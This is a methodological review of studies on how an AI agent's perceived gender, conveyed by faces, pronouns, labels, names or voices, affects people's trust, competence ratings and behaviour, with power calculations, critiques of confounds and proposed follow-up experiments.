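A test of three gender conditions has two degrees of freedom and needs a λ of about 9.6 for an 80% chance of success. With the text experiment's 1,157 participants, the smallest effect it could detect that reliably was therefore

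f = √(9.6 / 1,157) ≈ .09

The perceived gender of a face had a smaller effect on trust than this (f = .078). If the pronoun had affected trust just as strongly, λ would have been about 7, and the text experiment would have had about a one in three chance of missing the effect. For competence, where f was .095 with faces, the chance of missing an equal effect would have been about one in six. Among winners alone, who numbered only 378 in the text experiment, the chance of missing an effect on competence as large as the one with faces was about 30%. These risks are probably underestimates, because statistically significant effects tend to look larger than they are.

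Han and colleagues published thresholds for a test across all twelve combinations of conditions, which imply a λ of 16.9. Their gender tests needed a much smaller λ, so they could detect smaller effects than those thresholds suggest. Even so, finding no effect of a pronoun on trust is weak evidence that it had none.

### Participants judged the face's gender after the decision

The pronouns people read were assigned at random, but for faces, Han and colleagues grouped participants by the gender they saw, so these groups may have differed in other ways from the start.

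The timing makes this worse, because participants judged the face's gender after learning whether they had won. Someone who liked the manager may have seen softer, more feminine features in an indistinct face as a result. This is plausible because Dotsch and Todorov found that people picture a trustworthy face as slightly feminine, and *ChatGPT Is More Likely to Be Perceived as Male Than Female* (2023) reports that ChatGPT's perceived gender changes when people hear about its emotional support for users.

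A weak link of this kind would be enough to produce the result. An effect of .006 on trust corresponds to a correlation of about .08 (the square root of .006). If people's general liking for the manager correlated at .5 with their trust rating, a correlation of only about .16 between liking and how feminine they found the face would produce the whole effect. The analysis separated winners from losers, but it did not adjust for how pleased each winner was.

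Han and colleagues defend using participants' own ratings of the faces' gender because people disagreed about the faces, so these ratings measure more accurately what each person saw. They add that such disagreement is part of how people perceive AI in practice. This is a good reason to study perceived gender, but a designer wants to know whether giving a manager a feminine face will raise trust, and finding out requires comparing participants by the face they were assigned. That comparison would be less sensitive, since some people saw the "male" face as feminine, but a participant's mood could not bias it.

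The grouping rule also discards information. A participant who gave a face 6 for femininity and 5 for masculinity went into the same group as one who gave it 10 and 0.

Han and colleagues have put their anonymised data online, so anyone can check the reverse explanation. The bonus was random, so winners and losers who saw the same picture should have found it equally feminine on average. If winners found it more feminine, the outcome must have influenced how they saw the face. Participants also rated their satisfaction with the decision, so anyone could check whether satisfied people saw more femininity.

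### Other differences between the two experiments

The written descriptions of female and male managers differed only in their pronouns, but independent raters had rated the female composite faces as more competent than the male ones. Using those faces was like describing the female manager in slightly more flattering words.

The competence question also changed, since only the face experiment asked how competent the manager "appears". In both experiments, the researchers subtracted a baseline rating of how competent an AI manager is at making award decisions. The change in "competence" in the face experiment therefore partly reflects the switch from asking about decision-making skill to asking about appearance. The trust question still asked about the manager's evaluation, so the trust ratings are a fairer comparison.

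Trust has a different weakness. With six ratings, there are six chances of a false positive. The simplest correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests:

.05 / 6 ≈ .008

In the full face sample, the effect on competence passes the stricter test, which corrects for six tests (p = .002), but the effect on trust does not (p = .016). The statistically more convincing result is therefore for competence, the rating whose question was altered. The correction can be too strict when ratings are closely related, as these are, but the evidence on trust is still at best moderate.

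Participants also saw the face repeatedly, including while they rated the manager, but read the description only once, before the decision. This repetition may explain part of the difference between their effects, and a description that stayed on the screen might have had more influence.

Finally, the third gender condition differed between text and faces. In text it meant no information about gender, and with faces it meant a mixture of male and female features. Han and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that it mirrors real life, where people tend to infer a gender from a face even without a label. That may well be true, but the two tests of gender still did not compare the same three conditions.

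### Whether gender displaced competence

The competence cue had a weaker effect in the face experiment, and Han and colleagues base their other claim on this, that a face draws attention away from ability. The effect could also be weaker because a face that looks able is a weaker cue than a written statement of ability.

Han and colleagues argue that participants must have processed the faces differently from the text, because independent raters noticed the information the faces carried. The difference those raters saw ranged from about 0.7 standard deviations for the female faces to 1.4 for the male ones. But the raters only had to assess faces, while participants also had a puzzle and a bonus to think about. Han and colleagues report no matching test of the written descriptions, so nobody knows how large a difference readers saw between the able manager and the hesitant one. The faces may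 have had a weaker effect simply because they were a weaker cue.

Separating winners from losers raises another problem for the argument. The table gives the effect of each cue on ratings of competence, again as partial eta squared:

| Participants | Gender, text | Gender, faces | Competence cue, text | Competence cue, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winners | .010 | .020 | .002 | .009 |
| Losers | .001 | .006 | .014 | .002 |

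Overall, the figures don't show that the people who relied more on gender when they saw a face relied less on the competence cue. Winners responded most to the face's gender, but the competence cue also had more influence on their answers for this rating with faces than with text. The cue's influence fell among losers, for whom the gender effect was small and not significant. For leadership, however, the cue did lose influence among winners (.003 with faces, .011 with text). Some of these differences are probably noise.

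The low-competence faces were also blurry. Han and colleagues count the blur as a sign that the method worked, but it means that the faces differed in sharpness and femininity as well as in "competence", so competence alone may not explain the faces' effect on ratings.

### Good news and competent faces

Han and colleagues also claim that the feminine advantage depended on good news and a competent-looking face. Supporting either claim requires a significant interaction, but there was none in either experiment.

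The claim about competent-looking faces is the weaker of the two. Among winners, the interaction between perceived gender and the face's intended competence had an F of 0.002 for competence ratings (p = .998) and 0.113 for trust (p = .89). Values that far below 1 mean that the gender gaps were almost identical at the two competence levels. Han and colleagues based their claim on comparisons between pairs of faces at each level, which showed significant differences only at the high level. This is the same mistake as concluding that faces differ from text because an effect is significant with faces but not with text. The pattern may have arisen because the independent raters saw all three low-competence faces as fairly feminine. Few participants may therefore have classed those faces as masculine, which would leave a small group for the comparison.

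The claim about good news has more support, at least for trust, where the effect of gender was .021 among winners and .001 among losers. The contrast is less clear for competence, because losers showed a marginal preference for feminine faces (p = .0555). The researchers apply the term "marginal" to a similar result, the effect of gender on winners' fairness ratings (p = .0507).

An interaction is harder to detect than a main effect, so the experiment does not rule out an interaction with the outcome. Han and colleagues suggest that the outcome's strong effect on ratings may have hidden subtler effects, and they recommend repeated rounds or more gradual feedback.

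### Studies that vary gender and human likeness together

Varying both gender and human likeness in one experiment is a better way to compare faces with text. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Gender and Anthropomorphism in AI Avatar Design*, did this with a financial assistant in Hong Kong. Seven participants used an assistant with female avatars and seven used one with male avatars. Each participant did three financial tasks with no avatar, then three with each of three avatars, which were slightly, moderately and highly human-like. They rated the assistant after each set of tasks.

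Trust did not differ significantly between the female and male avatars at the last two stages, the only ones compared (p = .73 and .98). But with seven people per group, the study could reliably detect a difference only if the average ratings were more than one and a half standard deviations apart. That is about eight times the gap in trust that Han and colleagues found.

The study also provides little evidence on whether avatars increase the effect of gender. Chen and colleagues compared the two groups only at the later stages and did not compare those results with the stage that had no avatar. All participants went through the versions in the same order, so practice or boredom could be mistaken for an effect of human likeness. Emotional engagement changed significantly over the stages in the male-avatar group (p = .035) but not in the female-avatar group (p = .48). Without a direct comparison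 of the two changes, this doesn't show that the groups differed, and Han and colleagues' main contrast has the same flaw.

The interviews are more useful. Most participants said the avatar's gender made little difference when they wanted factual information, and some preferred an avatar with no clear gender. Several found female avatars familiar because many real bank assistants are women, and a few associated male avatars with authority on investments. People can hold such associations and still give both avatars similar scores. Chen and colleagues conclude that human likeness plays a significant role in trust, but this conclusion rests on the interviews, since trust scores did not change significantly across the four stages in either group.

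The earlier research that Han and colleagues use to support their account of text is hard to interpret. They cite *Female chatbots are helpful, male chatbots are competent?*, a 2022 study by Bastiansen, Kroon and Araujo, as evidence that gender stereotypes often don't affect judgements of text-only chatbots. But their introduction cites the same study for the claim that people often see female-coded systems as warmer and less competent. A result from text chatbots also could support only the text half of a comparison between text and faces. Cui and Yasseri, however, found large effects of a gender label in the same robber game, so gender seems to matter even without a face.

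Other designs leave out part of the comparison between faces and text. Lau and colleagues' job interviewer and Ghazali and colleagues' robot adviser always had a face. The Limerick office experiment included a plain chatbot, but only the avatars came in male and female versions.

It may also be wrong to treat text as less human than a face. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) reports an experiment with eight versions of an AI adviser and about 1,250 participants. The most machine-like version had a code for a name, a picture of a computer and a distant, procedural writing style. The most human-like version was called David, had a photograph of a person and wrote in a human style. Writing style did the most to make the adviser seem human. The photograph had a smaller, borderline effect, and the name had no effect by itself.

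Han and colleagues explain their results by anthropomorphism, but they didn't ask participants in either experiment how human the manager seemed. A chatty text manager might seem more human than a silent one with a blurry portrait. If gender matters because the manager seems human, a chatty text manager referred to as "she" could produce a larger effect than the feminine face did. If the effect depends on seeing a face, the writing style should make no difference.

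### An experiment that would answer the question

A single experiment could test the claim directly. Everyone would play the same game and read the same description of their manager, except for the pronoun. Researchers would randomly assign each participant "she" or "he", and either a matching face or no face. The description would stay on screen throughout, so the face would be the only addition for the groups that saw one.

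There should be dozens of faces for each gender, because nine faces, as in Reina and colleagues' study, can establish little about faces in general. A separate group would first rate them for femininity, competence, warmth and sharpness, so that the researchers could choose masculine and feminine sets that match on everything except gender. However, feminine faces may usually look warmer, so matching could remove part of the effect that a designer would get in practice. A second, unmatched set would show how much the difference in warmth contributes.

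Participants would answer identically worded questions, with any question about the manager's gender last. The main analysis would group managers by assigned gender. For trust and competence separately, the researchers would preregister one test of whether the gap between feminine and masculine managers is larger with a face than without.

This would take a much larger sample than either of the existing experiments. If the ambiguous faces fell halfway between the others and the groups were equal in size, the effect Han and colleagues found for trust amounts to a gap of about 0.19 standard deviations between feminine and masculine faces. For an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size with faces and none with text, four equal groups need a total of

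N = 16 × 2.8² / 0.19² ≈ 3,500

Here 2.8 is the number of standard errors that gives an 80% chance of reaching significance. The experiment would cost under £6,000 before platform fees at the rates Han and colleagues paid, which were £1.50 per person plus a £0.50 bonus for one player in three. If text produced half as large a gap as faces, the experiment would need about 14,000 people because the difference to detect would be half the size.

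The same experiment could test whether people rely less on information about ability when they see a face. Half the participants would read that the manager was a strong problem-solver and half that it was hesitant, and the researchers would compare the effect of this description with and without a face. In Han and colleagues' text experiment, the description had its largest effect on leadership ratings (.014). If a face eliminated an effect of that size, about 2,200 participants would be enough to detect the change.

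## Why feminine agents gain in some studies and lose in others

Feminine agents do better in some studies and worse in others, and even a conclusive test of faces against text would not explain why. The studies differ in the agent's job, what happened to the participant and what the researchers measured. Most collected ratings, but two recorded what people did. *Humanization of Virtual Assistants and Delegation Choices* (Yang, Palma and Drichoutis, 2023) let people hand a search task to an assistant with a woman's name, a man's name or no name. *The Impacts of AI Avatar Appearance and Disclosure on User Motivation* (Visser, van der Putten and Zohrehvand, 2024) gave players of an online game a masculine or feminine companion.

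| Study | Agent's role | Gender cue | Outcome for the participant | Measure | Result for the feminine agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, faces | Manager | Still face | Won or missed a bonus | Ratings | Higher trust and competence, mainly among winners |
| Han and colleagues, text | Manager | Pronoun | Won or missed a bonus | Ratings | No difference |
| Cui and Yasseri | Manager | Label | Won or missed a bonus | Ratings | Lower, mainly among losers |
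| Lau and colleagues | Job interviewer | Moving face, hair and clothes | None yet when rating trust | Ratings | No difference |
| Reina and colleagues | Prototype assistant | Still face | None | Ratings | No difference |
| Limerick office study | Assistant | Whole avatar and name | Had money to divide | Ratings and money | Equal trust, less money |
| Bazazi and colleagues | Partner in a game | Label | Depended on both players | Cooperation | More cooperation, but also more exploitation |
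| Yang and colleagues | Search assistant | Name | Earned more or less from a search | Delegation | No overall difference |
| Visser and colleagues | Game companion | Whole avatar | None from the companion | Seconds per level | Slightly faster play |

Task fit can explain some differences between jobs, but not why the three manager experiments disagree. Four other explanations are that people respond to AI faces as they do to any face, that the agent's role matters, that good and bad news bring out different stereotypes, and that ratings differ from behaviour.

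### Ordinary face perception

People give women's faces higher trust ratings even when no machine is involved. In *Effects of Facial Expression and Facial Gender on Judgment of Trustworthiness*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2018) asked 27 students at a Chinese university to rate 180 photographs from 1 (completely untrustworthy) to 7 (completely trustworthy). In a second experiment, 28 students rated the photographs twice, once while imagining a competitive situation and once while imagining a cooperative one. The last three columns give the average rating for women's faces minus the average for men's.

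| Expression | Women's faces | Men's faces | Gap | Gap when competing | Gap when cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 4.76 | 4.16 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Neutral | 4.12 | 3.69 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Angry | 2.81 | 2.59 | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that the effect of a face's gender is stable across situations. Their statistical test in the second experiment compared how much a smile or a scowl changed the ratings, so it did not test this conclusion directly. The average ratings support the conclusion for happy and neutral faces, but the gap between genders almost disappeared for angry faces.

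Feminine AI faces may have this advantage simply because women's faces do. The gap for neutral faces is larger than the one Han and colleagues found for trust in AI managers, which would be about a quarter of a point on the same scale. This explanation would also account for why a pronoun had no effect, since it doesn't give people a face to judge. The advantage of women's faces shrank when the face was angry, and the advantage of feminine managers similarly shrank when the manager had refused the bonus. If this explanation is right, we can learn little about attitudes to AI from the manager result.

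However, Dong and colleagues did not ask about competence, for which Han and colleagues had stronger statistical evidence. Lau and colleagues did not find the advantage in their job interview study, and their estimate was precise enough to make a gap of 0.43 unlikely. Perhaps three minutes of conversation replaced the first impression, or perhaps the four avatars happened to cancel it out. Reina and colleagues used too few faces to settle the matter.

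People may similarly treat an AI with a gender label as they would treat a man or a woman. Bazazi and colleagues cite earlier games between humans in which both men and women cooperated more with women, and people in their own experiment cooperated more with female-labelled AI than with male-labelled AI. But this can't explain why feminine agents sometimes do worse. The Limerick avatar Johanna looked like a woman and received less money, and the female label lowered ratings in Cui and Yasseri's manager game.

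### The agent's role

Research on roles suggests that feminine agents should do badly as managers and well as assistants. Han and colleagues cite work in which people often preferred male-coded agents for technical or evaluative jobs and female-coded agents for caring roles. Cui and Yasseri cite a study in which customers were more satisfied with female service robots than with male ones.

The experiments with visible agents found the reverse. Feminine faces raised ratings of a manager, but Euronews reported that the female-looking assistant in the Limerick office received less pay than the male-looking one.

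A different explanation of roles, based on who depends on whom, fits both results. Someone hoping for a bonus from an AI manager has reason to care about its intentions, and may welcome a face that suggests warmth. When people divide money with an AI assistant, they hold the power, and may expect a kind-looking assistant to accept a small share.

But the agent's role doesn't easily explain the label experiment. Cui and Yasseri's manager had the same power and job as Han and colleagues' manager, yet a female label lowered its ratings. Role also can't fully explain the Limerick study, where both avatars had the same role and the penalty appeared in pay but not in trust.

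### Good news and bad news

Cui and Yasseri suggest that people presume a male leader is competent and blame circumstances for his unwelcome decisions, but blame a female leader herself for hers. This may lead people to judge a woman's refusal more harshly than a man's. The expectation that women will be warm could add to this effect, because a feminine manager meets it by awarding a bonus and violates it by refusing one.

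This would explain why the feminine advantage appeared mainly among winners in one experiment and the penalty mainly among losers in the other. But both included winners and losers, so we can compare the two experiments at the same outcome.

In the experiment that labeled the agent female, the label lowered trust by more than a point among people who lost and had no clear benefit among those who won, although few people won. In the experiment that varied the face, a feminine face raised trust among winners, but the face's perceived gender made almost no difference among losers. Whether people got good or bad news can therefore explain at most why a gender difference grows or shrinks within an experiment, not why its direction changed between these two.

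None of the four explanations can account for the conflict between the two experiments that indicated gender with words. Cui and Yasseri used a label and found large differences, while Han and colleagues used a pronoun and found none. In both experiments, the managers had no gendered face and played the same role in the same game, with the same outcomes and similar rating scales.

The results may differ because Cui and Yasseri made gender more prominent than Han and colleagues did. Cui and Yasseri told participants in advance that they would learn their manager's type, gender or both, and displayed these again while participants waited for the decision. They also told participants that each AI had learned only from people of one gender. Han and colleagues' participants read "she" or "he" in a sentence about problem-solving. The difference could also be due to chance, because Cui and Yasseri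 divided a much smaller sample into many groups.

The manager experiments also lack a rating taken after participants had met the manager but before they heard its decision, so we can't tell whether winning creates the preference for feminine faces or losing removes it. Lau and colleagues' null result slightly favours the first explanation, because their ratings came before the interviewer's decision, but their interviewer talked, which makes it very different from a silent manager.

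### Ratings and behaviour

A person can rate an agent highly and still treat it badly. The Limerick experiment found this gap, with equal trust but unequal pay. If the gap were general, studies that measure behaviour should find feminine agents at a disadvantage more often than studies that measure ratings.

The delegation experiment by Yang and colleagues measured reliance with money at stake. Participants had to pick one of 35 cards. A green card worth 10 tokens was always visible. The others were face down, and all were worthless except a blue one worth 24 tokens and a red one worth 40. Each token was worth 10 cents.

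In each round, participants could search for themselves or delegate. If they searched, they chose their own probability of success, E, and paid 25E² tokens for it. Success revealed every card, so they could take the red one, and failure left them with the green one. The expected earnings were:

self-search = 40E + 10(1 − E) − 25E²

This is highest at E = 0.6, where it comes to 19 tokens. Delegating cost nothing, but a successful assistant always took the blue card. With a success rate of e, it earned:

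delegation = 24e + 10(1 − e) = 10 + 14e

An assistant with a 60% success rate therefore yielded 18.4 tokens on average, slightly less than a good self-search, and one with an 80% rate yielded 21.2. To maximise average earnings, someone should always have refused the weaker assistant and used the better one, whatever their names.

Of the study's 660 participants, 365 had a virtual assistant and the rest had a human one. Each person played ten rounds at each success rate. The table shows how often people delegated to the virtual assistants.

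| Success rate | "Jennifer" | "Charles" | No name | More profitable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62.4% | 57.7% | 62.5% | Search for oneself |
| 80% | 69.6% | 67.7% | 74.1% | Delegate |

When Yang and colleagues allowed for repeated choices by the same person, neither Charles nor Jennifer differed significantly at either success rate from the unnamed agent in how willing people were to delegate. At the lower success rate, people seemed significantly less willing to delegate to Charles than to Jennifer (p = .018), but that p value fits a test that treats one person's ten choices as if ten people had made them.

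Among women using the weaker assistant, naming it Charles reduced delegation by 13.0 percentage points compared with giving it no name. Naming it Jennifer reduced delegation by 10.6 points, although this result was only marginally significant. Men did not respond to the names. The effects of the two names on women differed by only 2.4 points, so having a name seems to have mattered more than its gender. Delegating to this assistant was the less profitable choice, so avoiding it was not a mistake.

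People responded differently to human assistants with the same names and success rates as the AI ones. Women delegated 12.2 points more to a weak human assistant called Charles than to an unnamed one. This counts against a broad version of the inheritance explanation, because it shows that people don't simply treat machines with men's and women's names as they treat men and women.

In a second experiment, 637 other people used a virtual assistant for ten rounds and rated how helpful and competent it was on a seven-point scale. A higher success rate raised the rating by about 0.7 points, but the names made no significant difference. Across the full samples, then, gender had no clear effect on either ratings or delegation.

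In one case, participants' later behaviour seemed to differ from their ratings. After rating the virtual assistant, participants chose a human assistant for the next ten rounds from two men and two women with the same success rate. Among women who had just used a weak virtual assistant, 73% chose a woman if the virtual assistant was called Charles, compared with 44% if it had no name. Yet women had not rated the weak Charles significantly lower than the weak nameless assistant. A bad experience with a male-named assistant may have made them less willing to choose a man. The effect appeared only among women and only after a weak assistant, so it needs replication.

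### A game with 72,500 players

The largest behavioural experiment took place in 2023 in *Find The Button*, a game on the online platform Roblox in which players look for a hidden button in one room after another. A third of the players had no companion. The rest played 15 levels with one of five avatars. On average, players rated two of the avatars as feminine and three as masculine. The researchers told half of the players with a companion that it was an AI. It actually followed a script, walking between fixed positions as if searching, then jumping to the next level once the player had found the button.

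Visser and colleagues found that players took 2.2 seconds longer per level with a masculine companion (p = .002). The researchers interpreted this as reduced effort. The difference is 0.04 standard deviations, about a fifth of the gap in trust that Han and colleagues found between feminine and masculine faces. The sample was large enough that even a trivial difference could be statistically significant.

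The analysis also seems to have included people who never saw a companion. Its degrees of freedom match all 72,903 players, and the published counts assign a companion avatar to every one of them, including those who played alone. That would dilute a real effect. If solo players contributed nothing to it, the difference among those who saw a companion would be

2.2 × 72,903 / 49,824 ≈ 3.2 seconds

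which is still very small.

It is also unclear whether slower play means less effort. Having any companion added 13 seconds per level, but *AI and Avatars* (Visser, 2023), the thesis behind the paper, reports that players with a companion were more likely to finish all 15 levels. (The thesis reports an increase of 3.3 percentage points, but its p value fits an increase of only about 0.6 points in a sample of this size.) Players may have slowed down because they were watching the companion or enjoying its company. The paper's discussion also contradicts its results by recommending a masculine companion for more intense play.

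The thesis also tested whether it mattered that the player's own avatar matched the companion. The regression covers about 5,900 people, apparently those who finished the game with a companion, and implies these average times per level:

| Player's own avatar | Feminine companion | Masculine companion |
|---|---|---|
| Feminine | 52.4 seconds | 53.8 seconds |
| Masculine | 50.1 seconds | 52.3 seconds |

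People played more slowly with masculine companions than with feminine ones, whether their own avatar was masculine or feminine. Visser concludes that they played faster when the two avatars differed in gender, but this was true only of players with masculine avatars. Players with feminine avatars and masculine companions were the slowest of all.

These players didn't rate the companion's trustworthiness or competence, so the experiment can't show a gap between ratings and behaviour. Nearly half of the game's players are 13 or younger, and they may respond differently from adults working with an AI.

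In the behavioural studies, people cooperated more with a female-labelled partner, delegated about equally to male-named and female-named assistants, and played slightly faster with a feminine companion. The clearest disadvantage for feminine agents was in pay. These results do not support a general rule that people rate feminine agents well but treat them badly.

People cooperate with an agent or delegate to it partly because they expect to gain from what it does, but they gain nothing more by paying an assistant after the work is finished. Someone might expect a feminine agent to be helpful and still feel that they owe it less. This could explain why the Limerick result differs from the others. A simpler possible explanation is that Johanna received less because she seemed less human than the male avatar.

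### Comparisons that are missing

Existing studies can separate some of these explanations. The manager game separates good news from bad, and the Limerick study separates trust from payment. Cui and Yasseri, and Yang and colleagues, compared humans with AI, but used labels and names rather than faces.

Researchers should use the same comparison with faces to test the inheritance explanation, which is that people respond to AI faces as they usually do to human ones. They could show all participants the same portraits, telling a random half that the portraits depict people and the other half that they represent AI systems. If the explanation is right, the trust gap between feminine and masculine portraits should be about the same in both groups. Asking participants to rate competence as well would show whether the same is true of competence.

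To separate the effects of role and measure, researchers would need to present the same avatars as managers to some participants and as assistants to others. All participants would rate the agent and then divide money with it. If the role matters, a feminine avatar should gain as a manager and lose as an assistant on both measures. If the measure matters, it should do worse when participants divide money than when they rate it, in both roles. Researchers would also need several avatars of each gender, matched for how human they seem.

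## Do ambiguous faces, or no face, avoid the effect?

Designers concerned about reactions to a gendered AI could give it a face without a clear gender, or no face. Han and colleagues suggest that gender-neutral pictures, or pictures that users choose, may reduce bias. Their face experiment provides some evidence on ambiguous faces, but that evidence is weaker than it first appears.

### Blended faces in the manager game

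The ambiguous faces were blends of the male and female composites. Independent raters placed the high-competence blend close to halfway between its two source faces in femininity. Their femininity ratings for the low-competence blend were not significantly higher than for the low-competence male face (p = .097), partly because that male face already looked fairly feminine.

Players saw the blends variously as male, female or neither, and Han and colleagues grouped players by how they rated their manager's femininity and masculinity. A manager counted as ambiguous only if the two scores were equal. A player who gave a blended face 5 for femininity and 4 for masculinity went into the feminine group, while one who gave the female composite two 5s went into the ambiguous group. So did anyone who gave two 0s, for a face that seemed to have no gender, or two 10s, for one that seemed both strongly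 masculine and strongly feminine. The results for "ambiguous faces" therefore describe players who gave tied scores, whichever face they saw.

The ambiguous managers' middling scores on trust and competence, not significantly different from either group's, could mean that ambiguity removes the gender effect. But the result would look the same if ratings simply rose with femininity. If the ambiguous managers were exactly halfway across the gap of about 0.19 standard deviations in trust, they were about 0.095 from each of the other groups. With three equal groups of about 450 people, the standard error of such a comparison is

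√(1/450 + 1/450) ≈ 0.067 standard deviations

A true gap of 0.095 would then reach significance only about 30% of the time. The real chance was probably lower, because equal scores on two eleven-point scales are likely to be much rarer than unequal ones.

It is more useful to ask whether ambiguity has a cost of its own, which means comparing ambiguous managers with the midpoint of the other two groups:

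cost of ambiguity = (feminine + masculine) / 2 − ambiguous

An ambiguous face should be rated midway between feminine and masculine faces if ambiguity itself has no effect, and lower if people dislike being unable to tell which a face is. Han and colleagues did not calculate this shortfall, but their ambiguous group scored no lower than the masculine one on trust and competence. The shortfall in their sample was therefore at most half the gap between feminine and masculine managers, or roughly a tenth of a standard deviation for trust.

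Ambiguous managers scored significantly below feminine ones in two of the more detailed comparisons, on fairness among winners and on leadership among losers. But six ratings, two outcomes and two competence levels allow 24 comparisons between feminine and ambiguous managers, and about one would be significant by chance alone. Han and colleagues describe a "consistent advantage" for feminine managers over both masculine and ambiguous ones, but among winners the advantage over ambiguous managers appeared on only one of the six ratings.

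A series of blended faces, from mostly male to mostly female, would show whether ratings rise steadily or dip in the middle, if researchers compared participants who saw different blends.

### Ambiguous voices

Research on voices gives more reason to expect lower ratings for ambiguous faces. *Gender-Ambiguous Voices and Social Disfluency* (*Psychological Science*, 2024) reports five preregistered studies with 3,684 adults. People rated products less favourably when the narrator describing them had an ambiguous voice than when the voice was clearly male or female. The researchers attribute this to unease, which they think comes mainly from unfamiliarity. If they are right, the effect could shrink as people hear more of these voices.

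The participants rated the product rather than the narrator. The equivalent for an AI manager would be that people like its decisions less, even if they don't rate the manager itself as less trustworthy. The manager game included a question about satisfaction with the decision, but Han and colleagues did not report how the answers varied with the face.

An ambiguous voice also doesn't sound ambiguous to everyone. Mooshammer and Etzrodt (2022), in *Gender Ambiguity in Voice-Based Assistants*, found that listeners rated such a voice as ambiguous overall, but that individual ratings spread widely towards one gender or the other. The average would be neutral even if half of all listeners heard a woman and half heard a man. A designer who checks only the average rating of a voice or face could easily conclude, wrongly, that most people find it ambiguous.

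### Different kinds of neutrality

People who read about "the manager" with no pronoun may never think about gender, whereas the mixed cues in a blended face may prompt them to work out whether it is male or female. The questions in the two experiments reinforced this difference. When Han and colleagues asked about the manager's gender, participants who read a description could answer "Gender unspecified". Participants who saw a face had to score its femininity and masculinity, and had no option to say that the question did not apply.

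Other experiments created agents without a clear gender in yet more ways:

| Experiment | What participants saw or read | Result for that agent |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, text | A description with no pronoun | No significant difference from "she" or "he" |
| Cui and Yasseri | A label giving the gender as unspecified | Women who lost rated it about as low as the female AI; men who lost rated it between the female and male AI |
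| Bazazi and colleagues | A label for a non-binary partner, or for one with no gender | Cooperation between the rates for female and male partners |
| Reina and colleagues | Computer-generated faces that earlier raters had found neutral | No significant difference from masculine or feminine faces |

These treatments are quite different. A non-binary label gives the agent a gender identity, while an "unspecified" label draws attention to information the researchers have withheld. It would be a mistake to pool the results to judge whether neutral agents do well or badly. Designers also can't assume that a neutral face will appeal to non-binary people, since Reina and colleagues' non-binary participants rated neutral faces no more highly than the others.

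### What users of a service chatbot preferred

*Rethinking feminized service bots* (Aumüller, Winklbauer and colleagues, 2024) reports a large study that tested abstract and gender-ambiguous avatars for a customer-service chatbot. According to *Who is ready for a gender-ambiguous chatbot?*, a talk on the same research, participants asked the bot for something simple, such as a bank's opening hours. They then reported what gender it seemed to have and how much they would like to use it, and picked their ideal design from abstract icons and male, female and ambiguous human-like avatars.

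Men had a significantly stronger preference for a female-looking chatbot than women did, and women were more open to ambiguous designs. An ambiguous avatar might reduce a company's goodwill somewhat among men but little among women, a difference that an overall average would not show. Han and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people can see a gender even in an ambiguous avatar. That fits poorly with their suggestion that gender-neutral pictures could stop people from automatically thinking about gender.

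People also had a significantly higher intention to use the chatbot when the gender they saw in it matched the one they preferred. Matching may make a chatbot more appealing, or people who liked the chatbot may have been more inclined to see their preferred gender in it. Either way, the study is better evidence about what people like than about trust or competence, because wanting to use a chatbot that looks up opening hours is very different from trusting a manager's judgement.

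### Gender without a face

People may still assign a gender to an agent that has no face. Han and colleagues describe a "robust male-default bias", in which people take an agent to be male unless something marks it as female. They cite another team's study, *He or she?* (2025), which found this bias in how people assign gender to chatbots, using both explicit and implicit measures. If the bias is general, many readers will assume that a text-only manager with no pronoun is a man.

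For *Most Americans say ChatGPT has no gender*, Verasight asked 1,000 US adults in December 2025 whether ChatGPT was male, female or some other gender, or had no gender. About 82% said it had no gender, 7% said it was female and 5% said it was male. The difference between 7% and 5% is too small to be reliable, but the results give no sign that people see ChatGPT as male by default.

The survey offered "no gender" as an answer. Researchers who found that people see ChatGPT as male had asked them to place it on a gender scale or give it a name, which pushes people towards a choice they might not otherwise make. Both results can be correct, because people may believe that software has no gender and still write "he" when they need a pronoun. This weak association matters for ratings of trust only if it affects judgement, and Cui and Yasseri's results suggest that it doesn't do so reliably. Women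 who lost the bonus rated the AI of unspecified gender far below the male one.

The job can also suggest a gender. *How Can I Help You?* described customer-service situations that people associate with men or with women, such as getting banking advice or asking for a bank's opening hours, without specifying the agent's gender. Participants' views of which gender would suit the agent changed with the situation. People might similarly assume that an AI manager without a face has the gender they associate with managing, which for senior jobs is still mostly male.

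### Four options for designers

An ambiguous face seems to be only a partial solution. In the manager game, it did not do detectably worse than a masculine face. But many people will still see it as a man or a woman, and the company can't control which. The voice studies also suggest that it could make people uneasy.

Another option is to vary the face, for instance by showing each user a masculine or feminine one at random. Han and colleagues showed each participant only one manager, so their experiment can't show how people would react to a system whose face changes. If both faces were equally common and the effect were as they measured it, average trust would be the same as with a face exactly halfway between the two. However, two people given identical decisions would trust the system to different degrees if they happened to be shown different faces. Random assignment would let a company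 measure the effect on its own users, which it couldn't do if everyone saw the same face.

The main evidence for using no face is the text experiment, in which a pronoun made no significant difference. But Cui and Yasseri found large differences with a gender label and without a gendered face, so a designer who removes the face would also have to avoid gendered names, voices and labels. Writing style could matter too, since people recognise masculine and feminine styles in a chatbot's text. Removing the face may also reduce trust. In the Limerick office study, participants trusted human-looking avatars more than a plain chatbot that ran on the same language model. However, if the avatars did no better work, users lose nothing by trusting the plain chatbot less, though the company might.

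Letting users choose an agent's gender avoids imposing one on everyone. According to Han and colleagues, Claudy and colleagues (2025) found that this choice can prompt people to correct for stereotypes, and that women sometimes chose agents that went against the stereotype in male-dominated fields. The finding concerns which agents people choose, though, and a woman who picks a female engineering adviser may not trust its advice any more or less.

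Letting users choose the face could also entrench stereotypes. If men prefer female-looking service bots, as the chatbot study found, many of them will choose one. Most people may also never change the default. TechRadar's *Why are so many AI assistants female by default* acknowledges that users can now change an assistant's voice, but argues that the default still matters for what it symbolises and reinforces. An applicant who can choose an AI interviewer's face will presumably pick one that they find trustworthy, so the system could gain every user's trust without earning it.

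### Raising trust without improving accuracy

People affected by an AI's decisions may worry that a company could win more trust by changing the system's face without changing its decisions. In the manager game, for example, winners trusted feminine-looking managers more, although every version of the manager chose at random. But Han and colleagues have not shown that swapping the picture would increase trust.

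It also provides little support for the most troubling worry, that a pleasant face stops people from challenging a bad decision. The face's perceived gender made almost no difference to trust among those who lost, who were the people with a reason to object.

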